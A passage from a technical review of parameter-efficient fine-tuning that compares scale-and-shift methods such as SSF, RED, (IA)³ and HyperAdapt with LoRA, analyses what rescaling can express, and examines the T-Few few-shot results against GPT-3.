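| Full fine-tuning | 68.9 | 74.2 | 70.0 |
| BitFit (offsets only) | 65.2 | – | 75.6 |
| SSF | 75.7 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| LoRA | – | 75.6 | 76.5 |
| Best adapter | – | 77.6 | 77.6 |

In Steitz and Roth's rerun, SSF's lead over full fine-tuning shrank from 6.8 points to 0.4. Mai and colleagues still found a lead of 6.0 points, but they only searched learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01, and Steitz and Roth got better results from full fine-tuning with 0.0001. Mai and colleagues' figure of 70.0% for full fine-tuning is therefore probably too low. SSF kept more of its lead on the fine-grained datasets, where Steitz and Roth measured 90.3% for SSF and 89.0% for full fine-tuning.

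SSF no longer leads the methods that train few parameters. Eight of the 14 methods in Mai and colleagues' comparison score higher. The best methods in both studies are adapters, small trainable networks inserted into each layer. Steitz and Roth's adapter has about as many parameters as SSF and also uses rescaling. Multiplying its output by a learned vector, channel by channel, raised accuracy on validation images from 76.0% to 76.5%.

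The change in BitFit's result is the most informative, because BitFit amounts to SSF without the scales. It was 10.5 points behind SSF in the original figures and is 0.4 behind after equal tuning, so most of the apparent benefit of rescaling came from a badly tuned baseline. The remaining difference varies by task. SSF is about 2 points ahead on average on the eight tasks about the structure of a scene, such as counting objects or estimating distances, and it leads by 85.6% to 78.6% on one of them (locating a simple shape). On satellite and medical images, SSF is about a point behind.

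Methods with similar averages can still learn different things. Mai and colleagues found that most pairs of methods disagreed on about 20% of the images in a task with photographs of textures, and on about 35% in a task with scenes from a video game-like environment.

They also qualify the claim that PEFT methods are more robust than full fine-tuning. Using CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, they confirmed that PEFT methods handle unfamiliar kinds of images much better. BitFit, for instance, averaged 55.4% on four such test sets, and full fine-tuning 42.5%. But simply averaging the fully fine-tuned weights with the original ones lifted full fine-tuning above the PEFT methods on both familiar and unfamiliar images. SSF was not tested, but there is little reason to expect it to be an exception.

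### Scales and shifts in language models

*Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to language models. Its method, RED, uses one scale and one shift on the output of each layer's feed-forward part. For Llama 2 7B, RED has 32 × 2 × 4,096 = 262,144 parameters, less than half as many as (IA)³ uses.

On GLUE, a set of English-language understanding tasks, RED averaged 87.9 with RoBERTa-large, compared with 86.9 for (IA)³, 88.1 for LoRA and 88.5 for full fine-tuning. With GPT-2 medium, RED did less well than LoRA at writing restaurant descriptions from data, with a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human-written texts) of 64.9 against LoRA's 67.4. After instruction tuning of Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rated the RED model's answers above reference answers 81.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for LoRA and 80.9% for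 full fine-tuning, but these differences are too small to establish a ranking.

RED's ablation looks like the opposite of SSF's. The average over three GLUE tasks was 82.4 with both vectors, 81.1 without the scales and 70.0 without the shifts. Nearly all of the drop from removing the shifts came from two tasks. The score fell from 68.1 to 46.9 on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and from 90.3 to 75.8 on MRPC, where it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing.

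Multipliers alone can work in language models. (IA)³ has no shifts, and in the same paper, with the same model, it scored 63.2 on CoLA and 87.1 on MRPC. But (IA)³ and RED apply their multipliers in different places. (IA)³ scales each neuron's write direction as a whole. RED multiplies the rows of the second feed-forward matrix, so it stretches or shrinks all write directions along the coordinates of the residual stream, which are arbitrary. A shift doesn't have this problem, because it can point in any direction. This would explain why RED depends so heavily on its shifts, although nobody seems to have tested it directly.

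A successor to RED fits the same pattern. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, edit the outputs of attention heads, whose coordinates are just as arbitrary (one could rotate them and rotate the output matrix back). They too found that offsets helped more than multipliers. Their method, JoLA, turns the output z of each head into

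(1 + g_m m) ⊙ z + g_a a

where m and a are learned vectors and g_m and g_a are learned gates between 0 and 1. A penalty on open gates pushes most of them to zero, so training itself decides which heads to edit and whether to multiply, add or do both.

With 200 training examples per task, JoLA raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on commonsense reasoning from 53.7% to 70.6% and LoRA to 66.6%, while RED lowered it to 46.2%. Lai and colleagues averaged each method's results over five training configurations, which lowers the scores of methods that need careful tuning. RED might do better with well-chosen settings, but these are hard to find with only 200 examples.

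### A shift with no scale at all

If most of the improvement comes from the shift, one could drop the scale. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) did this in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. Their "shift adapter" learns one vector per layer and adds it to the residual stream after that layer, for every token of every input. They tested it on 18 language models and 17 tasks with labeled answers, such as commonsense and science questions. Mean accuracy was 62.0% before training, 74.6% with the shift adapter and 74.5% with LoRA at rank 8. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 43,000 parameters and LoRA has 9.2 million.

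The idea came from analyzing LoRA, which adds a vector that depends on the input to the output of each matrix it adapts. Gröger and colleagues replaced this vector with a constant, its average over many inputs, and kept 85% of LoRA's gain on the 17 tasks. Subtracting the average and keeping only the part that varies preserved 61%. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the effects of the two parts overlap, and the constant part isn't strictly necessary.

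A shift adapter is more restricted than the shifts in SSF. SSF places many of its shifts inside a layer, where they pass through a softmax or a nonlinear function and can change the layer's output differently for different inputs. The shift adapter adds the same vector to the layer's finished output for every input. Later layers process that vector together with the rest of the residual stream, so its final effect varies, but the frozen weights produce all of the variation. Merging is also less convenient than in vision transformers, since 13 of the 18 language models have no offsets to fold a shift into.

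Gröger and colleagues found a clear limit to the method when they applied it to earlier stages of a model's pretraining. They trained OLMo-2-7B to answer in each of 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA succeeded with 40 to 42 of them and the shift adapter with only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter succeeded with 38 to 41. Evidently LoRA could build some of the ability itself, while the shift adapter's constant vector depended on pretraining to provide it.

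A constant vector can add new information as well as select abilities the model already has. Gröger and colleagues also trained shift adapters on arbitrary rules, such as a made-up table that assigns an answer to each word, and these did as well as LoRA. The model can't have learned the table in pretraining, so the added vectors held its contents, though the frozen model could already use a table.

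## What can rescaling compute, and what is out of its reach?

Rescaling can do very little to a single weight matrix. Rescaling the output of a matrix W is equivalent to replacing W with diag(l)W, which multiplies row i by lᵢ. Each output channel is the dot product of the input with one row. A multiplier can lengthen, shorten or reverse that row, or set it to zero, but it can't otherwise change its direction.

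The same limit is visible in input space. Channel i is positive on one side of the plane wᵢ · x = 0, where wᵢ is row i of the weight matrix, and negative on the other. A nonzero multiplier leaves that plane in place, although a negative one swaps the two sides. The shift in SSF moves the plane parallel to itself, whereas LoRA and full fine-tuning can tilt it.

### High rank with few free numbers

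Rescaling changes the weights by diag(l)W − W = diag(l − 1)W. If W is invertible, the rank of this change equals the number of multipliers that differ from one. For an invertible matrix of width 4,096, 4,096 multipliers can therefore produce a change of rank 4,096, the highest possible. LoRA at rank 1 trains twice as many numbers but produces a change of rank 1.

The rank of the change is at most the rank of W, as Gurung and Campbell (2025) note in *HyperAdapt* for both (IA)³ and SSF. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives an inequality that also implies this bound. The rank of an entry-by-entry product is at most the product of the two matrices' ranks, and the change is the entry-by-entry product of W and a rank-one matrix whose rows are each constant.

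HyperAdapt scales both the rows and the columns of a matrix. After fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B with it on 170,000 commonsense questions, Gurung and Campbell counted the singular values above 0.01 in the change to each weight matrix. The count was close to full rank for most matrices; the exceptions were the attention query and output matrices.

Rescaling can make high-rank changes to a weight matrix W, but it has few degrees of freedom. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the changes it can make form a space of 4,096 dimensions, while the space of all possible changes has 16.8 million. *ScaLoRA* (2025) raises the same objection to HiRA, which multiplies W entry by entry by a trained low-rank matrix. HiRA's changes can also have a high rank, but if the trained matrix has rank 1, they stay on a surface of 8,191 dimensions for a W of this size. According to *ABBA-Adapters* (2025), HiRA fits a desired change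 better than LoRA only if the entry-by-entry ratio of that change to W has low rank. Rescaling can fit a change exactly only if that ratio is constant along each row.

A very small example shows the difference. Let W be the identity matrix on two channels, so that the layer outputs (x₁, x₂), and let the target be (x₁ + x₂, x₂). The required change is

[0 1; 0 0] = (1, 0)ᵀ (0, 1)

where the semicolon separates the rows. This has rank 1, so LoRA at rank 1 fits the target exactly. Rescaling can only produce (l₁x₁, l₂x₂), and no choice of l₁ brings x₂ into the first output. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the best multipliers are both one. Training would leave the layer exactly where it started, with a mean squared error of 1 in the first output.

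Rescaling can also make some changes that low-rank LoRA can't. Setting both multipliers to −1 turns (x₁, x₂) into (−x₁, −x₂). The change is −2 times the identity matrix, which has rank 2, so LoRA at rank 1 can't produce it. Flipping the sign of every channel in a 4,096-channel layer would take LoRA at rank 4,096.

Whether the extra rank helps in practice seems to depend on the model. Gurung and Campbell trained Llama 3 8B on 10,000 math problems and averaged its accuracy over six tests. HyperAdapt, which scales both rows and columns, reached 75.5%. LoRA reached 66.0% at rank 1, with the same number of parameters as HyperAdapt, and 76.7% with 34 times as many. Scaling only the rows gave 71.6%, and scaling only the columns gave 70.7%. With Qwen-2.5-7B, HyperAdapt and both versions of LoRA scored between 86.9% and 87.1%.

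### What a second layer adds

Gurung and Campbell write that their reweighting "adapts existing representations rather than inventing new structure". That is a fair description for one matrix in isolation, but it no longer holds once a nonlinear layer follows.

Suppose channel a in the first layer is 1 when the input has property A and 0 otherwise, and channel b does the same for property B. A neuron in the second layer computes ReLU(a + b − 0.5), so it responds to "A or B". With multipliers on the two first-layer channels, it computes

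ReLU(l_a a + l_b b − 0.5)

The table gives its activation for four choices of multipliers.

| l_a, l_b | Neither | A only | B only | Both | The neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | A or B |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | A and B |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | A but not B |

Setting channel b to zero turns a detector of "A or B" into a detector of A, even though the second-layer neuron keeps its weights of 1 and 1 and its offset of −0.5, and no new direction has been learned. The third row is perhaps the most surprising, because weakening both channels is enough to turn "or" into "and".

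Rescaling can't make the neuron respond only when exactly one of the two properties is present, because l_a and l_b would each have to be above 0.5 while their sum was at or below 0.5. It also can't make the neuron respond to a property C if neither channel carries any information about C. More generally, if a frozen network maps two inputs to the same activations before the first multiplier acts, no later multiplier can separate them. (IA)³ acts from the first layer onward, so it loses little information this way, but it may lack a channel that has already computed something useful from that information.

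### Mixing fixed pieces

A second matrix helps even without a nonlinear function in between. If a rescaled hidden layer sits between the matrices W₁ and W₂, together they compute

W₂ diag(l) W₁ = l₁w₁r₁ᵀ + l₂w₂r₂ᵀ + l₃w₃r₃ᵀ + …

where rⱼ is the direction that hidden unit j reads from and wⱼ the direction it writes to. Each unit contributes a fixed matrix of rank one, and its multiplier sets how much of that matrix goes into the sum.

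With enough units, the sum can equal any matrix, including the one that a single layer couldn't reach. Take four hidden units that compute x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂ and again x₁ + x₂, and let them write along (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With all multipliers at one, the output is (2x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁). With the multipliers (−0.5, −0.5, 1.5, 0.5), the first output becomes

−0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1.5(x₁ + x₂) = x₁ + x₂

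and the second becomes

−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5(x₁ + x₂) = x₂

which is the target (x₁ + x₂, x₂) from before. These four units can produce every other 2 × 2 matrix too, because such a matrix has four entries and the four multipliers give four independent equations. With three hidden units there would be three unknowns for four equations, and most targets would have no solution. For d inputs and d outputs, one needs d² hidden units. Much of the theory of rescaling rests on this count.

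### Training only scales and shifts in a random network

In a pretrained network, it is hard to tell whether the multipliers created a function or the network already had it. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, used ResNets, which are convolutional networks with skip connections, without pretraining. They froze all the weights at their random starting values, including those of the output layer, and trained only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers. Because these act before the ReLU, the setup is closer to SSF than to (IA)³.

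On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a 110-layer ResNet reached 69.5% accuracy with 8,300 trained parameters. Guessing gives 10%, and training all 1.7 million parameters gives 93.3%. Accuracy rose with more random channels. A 14-layer network reached 48%, or 73% when made 32 times wider, and an 866-layer network reached 82%. Adding depth helped more than adding width. A 434-layer network beat the wide 14-layer one by seven percentage points with slightly fewer trained parameters.

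ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, was much harder. The best network, with 200 layers, put the right class among its top five guesses for 32% of the images. When Frankle and colleagues trained the output layer as well, this rose to 57%, while training the output layer alone gave 2.7%.

To check whether any small set of trained numbers would do as well, they also trained two randomly chosen weights in each channel instead of a scale and a shift. Accuracy was 17 to 21 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and never exceeded 4% on ImageNet. Matching the scale and shift on CIFAR-10 took between 8 and 16 such weights per channel, which suggests that a number controlling a whole channel has more effect than an ordinary weight does.

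The networks learned, in part, to disable some of their random channels. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the scales ended up within 0.01 of zero, compared with 4% when all parameters were trained, and setting them to exactly zero didn't affect accuracy. A quarter of the scales were negative.

These networks weren't pretrained, so the scales and shifts must have built the functions they computed from random parts. The architecture helped, because even random convolutions respond to local patterns in an image. Frankle and colleagues point out that they didn't separate the effect of the scales and shifts from that of the normalization itself.

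### How wide the random network must be

*The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos, 2023) proves that a large enough random network can exactly reproduce any network of a given size when only its scales and shifts are tuned. The target is a fully connected ReLU network with l layers of width d, and its inputs are vectors of length at most one. The frozen network has twice as many layers, with widths that alternate between d² and d, and its weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, some choice of scales and shifts makes the two networks equal on every such input.

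The proof replaces each target layer with two random ones. Large shifts push every neuron in the wide layer above its ReLU threshold, so the layer behaves linearly, and the next layer's shifts subtract the constant this adds. The two layers together then multiply their input by W₂ diag(γ) W₁, the sum of fixed pieces from the four-unit example. Matching this product to the target matrix means solving d² linear equations for d² scales. The main technical step is to show that random weights practically never make these equations degenerate.

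For a target layer of width d = 100, the wide layer needs d² = 10,000 units. The construction uses two million frozen random weights and 10,000 scales to reproduce a matrix with 10,000 weights, so it doesn't reduce the number of values to find. A target matrix of rank r needs a width of only about dr. With skip connections, the layers can have width d, but replacing one target layer then takes d + 1 of them, and the total number of weights still grows as d³.

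*Batch Normalization Is Sufficient for Universal Function Approximation in CNNs* (Burkholz, 2024) extended the result to convolutional networks and to most common activation functions, though the match is approximate for some of these. The proof also uses the second layer's scales, which lowers the required width slightly, from d² to d² − d + 1 in the fully connected case, but excludes some unusual targets. The proof suggests why Frankle and colleagues saw so many channels switched off. Every additional output channel adds equations, so a layer that is too narrow to control all its outputs may do better with fewer of them. Uncontrolled random outputs would also disturb the next layer.

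Burkholz then carried out the construction for a trained 18-layer convolutional network with 64 channels in most layers. This target network scored 94.12% on CIFAR-10, and a random network with calculated scales and shifts scored 94.1%. On CIFAR-100, the target scored 70.46% and the random network scored 70.34%. The method needs 36,801 random channels to imitate a layer with 64 channels and 3 × 3 filters.

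Ordinary gradient descent can fail to find such scales even when they exist. Burkholz trained the scales and shifts of a random network large enough to match a target with 100 channels per layer. The network reached 90.35%, while the fully trained target scored 94.94%.

LoRA works with a much smaller frozen network than rescaling does. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved that LoRA can turn a random ReLU network into any target network of the same width d if the random network is deeper or the rank is high enough. If the random network has M layers for each layer of the target, a rank of d/M suffices, along with new offsets. For width 100 and M = 4, that is rank 25, or about 20,000 trained numbers for each target layer. The rescaling construction trains 10,000 scales but needs a hidden layer 100 times as wide as the target's. Both methods train at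 least about as many numbers as the 10,000 weights in the target layer, as one would expect if the target can be anything.

### Without shifts, and with nothing else

These constructions need shifts to keep the ReLUs' inputs positive, and (IA)³ has no shifts. A network with one hidden layer and a single output doesn't need them. Each neuron's activation is multiplied by lⱼwⱼ on its way to the output, where lⱼ is the neuron's learned multiplier and wⱼ is its output weight. As long as wⱼ isn't zero, lⱼwⱼ can be any number, so training the multipliers is equivalent to training the output layer. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier theory showing that a wide random layer with trained output weights can approximate any continuous function. With several outputs, training the multipliers is no longer equivalent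 to training the output layer, because one multiplier scales all of a neuron's output weights together.

Williams and colleagues studied the opposite restriction, in which only the offsets of the hidden neurons can change. They proved that a wide enough random network can still approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. This works because, among very many random neurons, some will happen to have almost the right weights and offsets, and strongly negative offsets can silence the rest. A multiplier of zero also silences a neuron, so (IA)³ could select the same neurons if their frozen offsets were random too.

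A proof of this kind needs widths that Williams and colleagues call "exceedingly massive", but they found that far fewer neurons are enough in practice. They took one random network with 32,000 hidden neurons and trained a separate set of offsets for each of seven image tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits or items of clothing. The network did nearly as well as a fully trained one on most tasks and clearly worse on one, recognizing handwritten Japanese characters. Each task required training 32,000 numbers, compared with about 25 million for full training.

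### What this means at the size of a real model

These results show that scales and shifts can turn a random network into a good image classifier. Since that network was never pretrained, rescaling can do more than select functions that pretraining has already built.

But language models are far too narrow for the constructions to work at full size. A feed-forward layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons. Even if these behaved linearly, which (IA)³ cannot make them do, they would be enough only for an arbitrary map between 104 input directions and 104 output directions, since 104² is 10,816. The multipliers could not also control what happens in the rest of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. An arbitrary map of the full width would need 16.8 million neurons in that one layer. An attention head in T0-3B has 64 value channels, which would be enough for an arbitrary map between 8 input and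 8 output directions.

Depth adds more multipliers, but the total is still small. (IA)³ trains 540,672 numbers in T0-3B, so it can't reproduce every network with a million independent weights, let alone every function that full fine-tuning could reach by changing 2.85 billion weights. Fewer multipliers are enough only if the target fits the frozen weights well, as Burkholz notes for random networks. How well a pretrained model's weights fit a typical new task has to be tested, and the answer affects what the successes of (IA)³ show about fine-tuning.

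There is little theory on this point so far. For LoRA, Zeng and Lee showed that the required rank falls as the frozen network gets closer to the target. Giannou and colleagues list three questions as open: the corresponding result for scales and shifts, the case of transformers, and proofs of what such tuning can't do.

Gurung and Campbell tested a transformer, RoBERTa-large, with random weights on six language understanding tasks. Scaling the rows and columns of its weight matrices gave an average score of 47.1, compared with 86.0 for the pretrained model. But with random weights, LoRA also reached only 48.8 and full training 45.1. The scores were probably low because the tasks have too little data to teach a model English from scratch, so we can't learn much from this experiment about the limits of scaling.

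Some practical methods add random directions to a pretrained model and train only their scales. *VeRA* (2023) adds the product of two frozen random matrices to each adapted weight matrix, shares the same pair across all layers, and learns two scaling vectors per layer. *RandLoRA* (2025) sums enough of these products that the change can have full rank. It trains d²/r + d numbers for a matrix of width d, where r is the rank of each random product. At width 4,096 and rank 32, that is 528,384 numbers for one matrix, about as many as (IA)³ trains for all of T0-3B.

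Comparing VeRA with HyperAdapt gives some idea of how much pretrained directions help, since both train only scales and use similar numbers of them. VeRA scales random directions, while HyperAdapt scales the rows and columns of the pretrained weight matrices. Gurung and Campbell tested both on arithmetic and commonsense reasoning with three language models. HyperAdapt did better in five of the six comparisons, by 0.4 to 8.8 points. The exception was arithmetic with Qwen-2.5-7B, where VeRA scored 88.1% and HyperAdapt 86.9%.

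## How well does rescaling work with a few dozen examples?

The study that made (IA)³ known tested how well a pretrained model's weights suit new tasks with very little data. Liu and colleagues wanted an alternative to few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, in which the user puts solved examples into the prompt and the model answers a new question without any training. Their recipe, T-Few, instead trains (IA)³ vectors on the same few dozen examples. It also uses a specially prepared base model, two extra training losses and the same settings for every task.

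A T-Few model with 11 billion weights scored 72.4% on a collection of language tasks, while GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and the examples in its prompt, scored 66.6%. T-Few combines the vectors with other ingredients, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to the vectors.

### A base model trained on many tasks

Webson, Raffel and colleagues introduced the base model, T0, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They started from T5+LM, a version of T5 with extra training in predicting the next token, and fine-tuned all of its weights on dozens of datasets rewritten as prompts. For example, they turned a pair of questions from a website into a prompt to judge whether the questions were duplicates. They wanted a model that could handle new kinds of tasks without any examples.

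To test this, they kept four kinds of task out of the training. Liu and colleagues used nine datasets of these kinds. Three ask for the best continuation of a text (COPA, HellaSwag and Story Cloze), three ask whether one statement follows from another (ANLI, CB and RTE), two ask what a pronoun or a blank refers to (WSC and Winogrande), and one asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC). ANLI has three parts scored separately, so an average across the nine datasets covers eleven scores.

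Guessing would give 41.7% on average. Without examples, the results Webson and colleagues list for the 11-billion-weight models average 43.2% for T5+LM and 62.5% for T0. Multitask training therefore raised the average by 19.3 points, from near chance, before anyone trained a rescaling vector.

For the few-shot tests, Liu and colleagues used the same number of examples per dataset as GPT-3's developers, between 20 and 70. They drew five different training sets for each dataset and trained for 1,000 steps with eight examples per step. At the median training set size of 41 examples, each example came up almost 200 times, each time with a randomly chosen prompt wording. They reported the median accuracy over all wordings and all five training sets.

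### Ranking the possible answers

These tests use rank classification, in which the program computes the model's probability for each possible answer and picks the most probable one, instead of having the model write an answer.

This favors short answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the right answer has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and a wrong answer has one token with a probability of 0.1. The right answer's total probability is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so the wrong answer wins. Length normalization corrects for this by averaging the logarithms over the answer's T tokens:

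β(x, y) = (1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the question, y is the answer and y_<t stands for the tokens before token t. The right answer now scores log 0.5 = −0.69 and the wrong one log 0.1 = −2.30, so the right answer ranks higher.

The standard training loss is L_LM = −β(x, y) for the right answer y. It ignores the wrong answers, although the test compares the right answer with them. Liu and colleagues therefore added two losses that take them into account. The unlikelihood loss penalizes the model for giving probability to the tokens of wrong answers:

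L_UL = − [ Σ_n Σ_t log(1 − p(ŷ_n,t | x, ŷ_n,<t)) ] / Σ_n T_n

where ŷ_n is the n-th wrong answer and T_n its length. The length-normalized loss treats the answers as competitors and rewards the model when the right one has the best average score:

L_LN = −log [ exp β(x, y) / ( exp β(x, y) + Σ_n exp β(x, ŷ_n) ) ]

In the example, the exponentials are 0.5 and 0.1, so L_LN is −log(0.5/0.6) = 0.18, L_UL is −log(0.9) = 0.11, and L_LM is 0.69. If the wrong answer's probability rose to 0.4, L_LM would stay at 0.69, but L_UL would rise to 0.51 and L_LN to 0.59. T-Few adds the three losses without weighting them, because a few dozen examples are not enough to tune the weights.

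### Building the recipe on the smaller model

Liu and colleagues designed T-Few on T0-3B, which averages 51.6% without any training on the new tasks. Full fine-tuning with the standard loss raised this to 60.7%. In the main text, they write that adding a length-normalized loss improved it to 62.7% and that adding an unlikelihood loss as well gave 63.3%. But their appendix shows that 62.7% is the result for the unlikelihood loss alone and that the length-normalized loss alone gave 63.25%, so adding the unlikelihood loss to it made practically no difference in full fine-tuning.

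They then kept both losses and replaced full fine-tuning with (IA)³, which reached 64.6%. None of the nine other PEFT methods they tried did better than full fine-tuning. LoRA at rank 4 averaged 62.8%. Prompt tuning, which trains only a few vectors placed in front of the input, never exceeded 53%, hardly more than the model scored without training.

(IA)³ scored 1.3 points higher than full fine-tuning, but about two fifths of that lead comes from COPA, where (IA)³ scored 87% and full fine-tuning 81%. COPA's test set has only 100 questions, and the middle half of the full fine-tuning results on it spanned 11 points. It would be safer to conclude that rescaling matched full fine-tuning in this comparison, which is still remarkable with only 540,000 multipliers.

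Finally, Liu and colleagues trained the vectors for 100,000 steps on the mixture of tasks that T0 had learned from, then used the result as the starting point for each new task instead of starting the vectors at one. This raised the average from 64.6% to 65.8%.

### Where T-Few beat GPT-3

After settling on the recipe, they applied it to the 11-billion-weight version of T0. The table splits the eleven scores into five for tasks that test whether one statement follows from another and six for other tasks.

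| Average accuracy (%) | Does it follow? (5 scores) | Other tasks (6 scores) | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, examples in the prompt | 53.2 | 77.8 | 66.6 |
| T0, no examples | 57.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 |
| T-Few | 65.4 | 78.2 | 72.4 |

Nearly all of T-Few's lead over GPT-3 comes from the first group, where T0 was already ahead without seeing any examples. On the other tasks, T0 was 11 points behind GPT-3 and T-Few was barely ahead. T-Few still trailed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, by 67.1% to 79.3%.

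The table also corrects T0's published average. Liu and colleagues give it as 66.9%, but the eleven T0 scores in their own appendix average 62.5%. The 66.9% is the average of the six scores in the second group, so they probably left out the other five by mistake. Their averages for T-Few and GPT-3 include all eleven. T-Few's gain over T0 is therefore 9.9 points, rather than the 5.5 implied by the published average.

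The comparison with GPT-3 changes both the model and the method, so it can't show that training is better than prompting in general. Liu and colleagues tried putting examples into T0's prompt, but accuracy fell as they added more, probably because T0's multitask training used prompts without examples. T5+LM reached 49.6% with examples in its prompt, but it lacks T0's multitask training.

### What produced the gain?

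An experiment in which Liu and colleagues removed ingredients from the large model gives a partial answer. These are the average accuracies with (IA)³:

| | Standard loss only | With both added losses |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors start at one | 69.7 | 70.8 |
| Vectors pretrained on T0's tasks | 68.3 | 72.4 |

Plain (IA)³, without pretrained vectors or added losses, improves on T0 by 7.2 points, almost three quarters of the total gain. Some of this improvement may be due to scoring, since the T0 figures come from Webson and colleagues, who didn't use length normalization. Length normalization matters most for HellaSwag, where the answers are long. T0 scored 33.7% on HellaSwag and plain (IA)³ scored 52.7%, a difference that accounts for 1.7 of the 7.2 points.

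Liu and colleagues report that removing the added losses lowers accuracy by 4.1 points, but removing both the losses and the pretraining lowers it by only 2.5. (The table gives 72.4 − 69.7 = 2.7.) Removing both does less damage because pretraining the vectors raises accuracy by 1.6 points with the added losses but lowers it by 1.4 points without them.

One or two datasets probably didn't cause this reversal, since pretraining improved all eleven scores with the added losses and lowered ten of the eleven without them. Liu and colleagues don't explain it, and it contradicts their statement that each ingredient consistently improves the average.

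When the vectors start at one, the added losses raise the overall average only because they raise HellaSwag from 52.7% to 64.5%. The average of the other ten scores stays at 71.4%. With pretrained vectors, the losses help on almost every dataset.

The large-model experiment has no result for LoRA or full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether rescaling was better than other methods trained on the same examples. The results for T0-3B suggest that the choice of method mattered much less than whether the model was trained on the examples at all. The complete recipe scored 14.2 points higher than T0-3B without this training, and full fine-tuning with both losses accounted for 11.7 of those points.

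T-Few is good evidence that a small number of multipliers can adapt a model that already answers questions of this general kind. It is much weaker evidence about what pretraining on raw text provides. Multitask training had changed every weight of T0 and contributed 19 points, about twice as much as T-Few added afterwards. Some of the features that the vectors used may have come from that stage. (Whether rescaling can replace such training is the subject of the next section.)

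Every task also required the model only to choose from a short list of answers, not to write a sentence. A vector could therefore succeed by making "yes" more likely relative to "no" in the right cases. Liu and colleagues left summarization and other writing tasks for future work.

### RAFT

They had designed the recipe on the same nine datasets, so it was important to test it on new tasks. They used RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical classification tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions or finding complaints on Twitter. Each task has 50 training examples, and the test labels are secret, so nobody can tune a method on them.

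T-Few averaged 75.8% and was the first method to beat the human baseline, which averaged 73.5%. The next-best method averaged 69.6% and GPT-3 averaged 62.7%. T-Few beat the human baseline on seven of the 11 tasks, by more than 12 points in identifying AI safety research and in classifying terms of service. It was far behind on hate speech in tweets (58.6% against 72.2%).

Liu and colleagues made one adjustment to the recipe, for the banking task. Computing the unlikelihood loss over its 77 possible answers took too much memory, so they switched that loss off and listed the answers in the prompt.

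The published RAFT results show that the recipe works on unfamiliar classification tasks without new settings. They are weaker evidence of how much the vectors contribute, because they don't include T0 without the vectors or with another PEFT method.

### What it costs

Few-shot prompting requires no training, but the model has to process the examples along with each question. For the median task, GPT-3 processes 41 examples of 98 tokens each, plus 103 tokens for the new question and its possible answers. Liu and colleagues estimate that this takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. T-Few processes only the 103 tokens and needs 1.1 × 10¹² operations, over a thousand times fewer.

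Three factors make up this ratio. The largest is that the model processes about 40 times fewer tokens. The other two are unrelated to (IA)³. The model is 16 times smaller, and its division into an encoder and a decoder halves the work again because each token passes through only one of them.

Storing the keys and values of the examples avoids most of the repeated reading. GPT-3 would then need only about 32 times as many operations as T-Few. But at four bytes per number, the stored keys and values for the median task would take about 38 gigabytes, roughly 9,000 times as much as T-Few's vectors.

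Training the vectors for one task took about half an hour on a single A100 graphics processor and cost about $2 at 2022 prices. This training took 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, equal to about 20 GPT-3 predictions when the examples are not stored, or somewhat under 800 when they are. Pretraining the vectors took about a day on four A100s, as much processor time as adapting the model to 190 tasks, but it is done only once.

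### Prompting and training on the same model

Later studies have made the comparison that T0 didn't allow, though with methods other than (IA)³. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) gave Qwen3-4B-Base four examples of a task, either in the prompt or as training data for LoRA. (IA2 is their own method and is unrelated to (IA)³.) Prompting did far better on the sentiment of film reviews (85.4% against 65.2%) and on true-or-false questions (66.0% against 52.4%). LoRA did slightly better on science questions and the sentiment of financial news, but it was overconfident on most tasks.

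Mishra and colleagues then added a step before the usual training. They trained the model to reproduce, without the examples, the activations it had when the examples were in its prompt. Accuracy on the film reviews rose to 90.4%, above both prompting and the usual training alone. Four examples are far fewer than T-Few used, but the result shows that training on very little data can miss a solution the model can already find when the same data is in its prompt.

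With more examples, a small trained model can still beat a large prompted one. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights scored 58% on a test about sports after training on 100 examples with further examples in its prompt, while a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights scored about 47% with prompting alone. Both models were told to answer without reasoning first, and neither score is far from the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions.

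### Later comparisons with LoRA

LoRA did better than (IA)³ in most later tests on small datasets. Nwaiwu (2025), in *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning for low-resource text classification*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, on 1,000 examples per task. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's members that a model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct.

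| F1 score | Amazon reviews | News topics |
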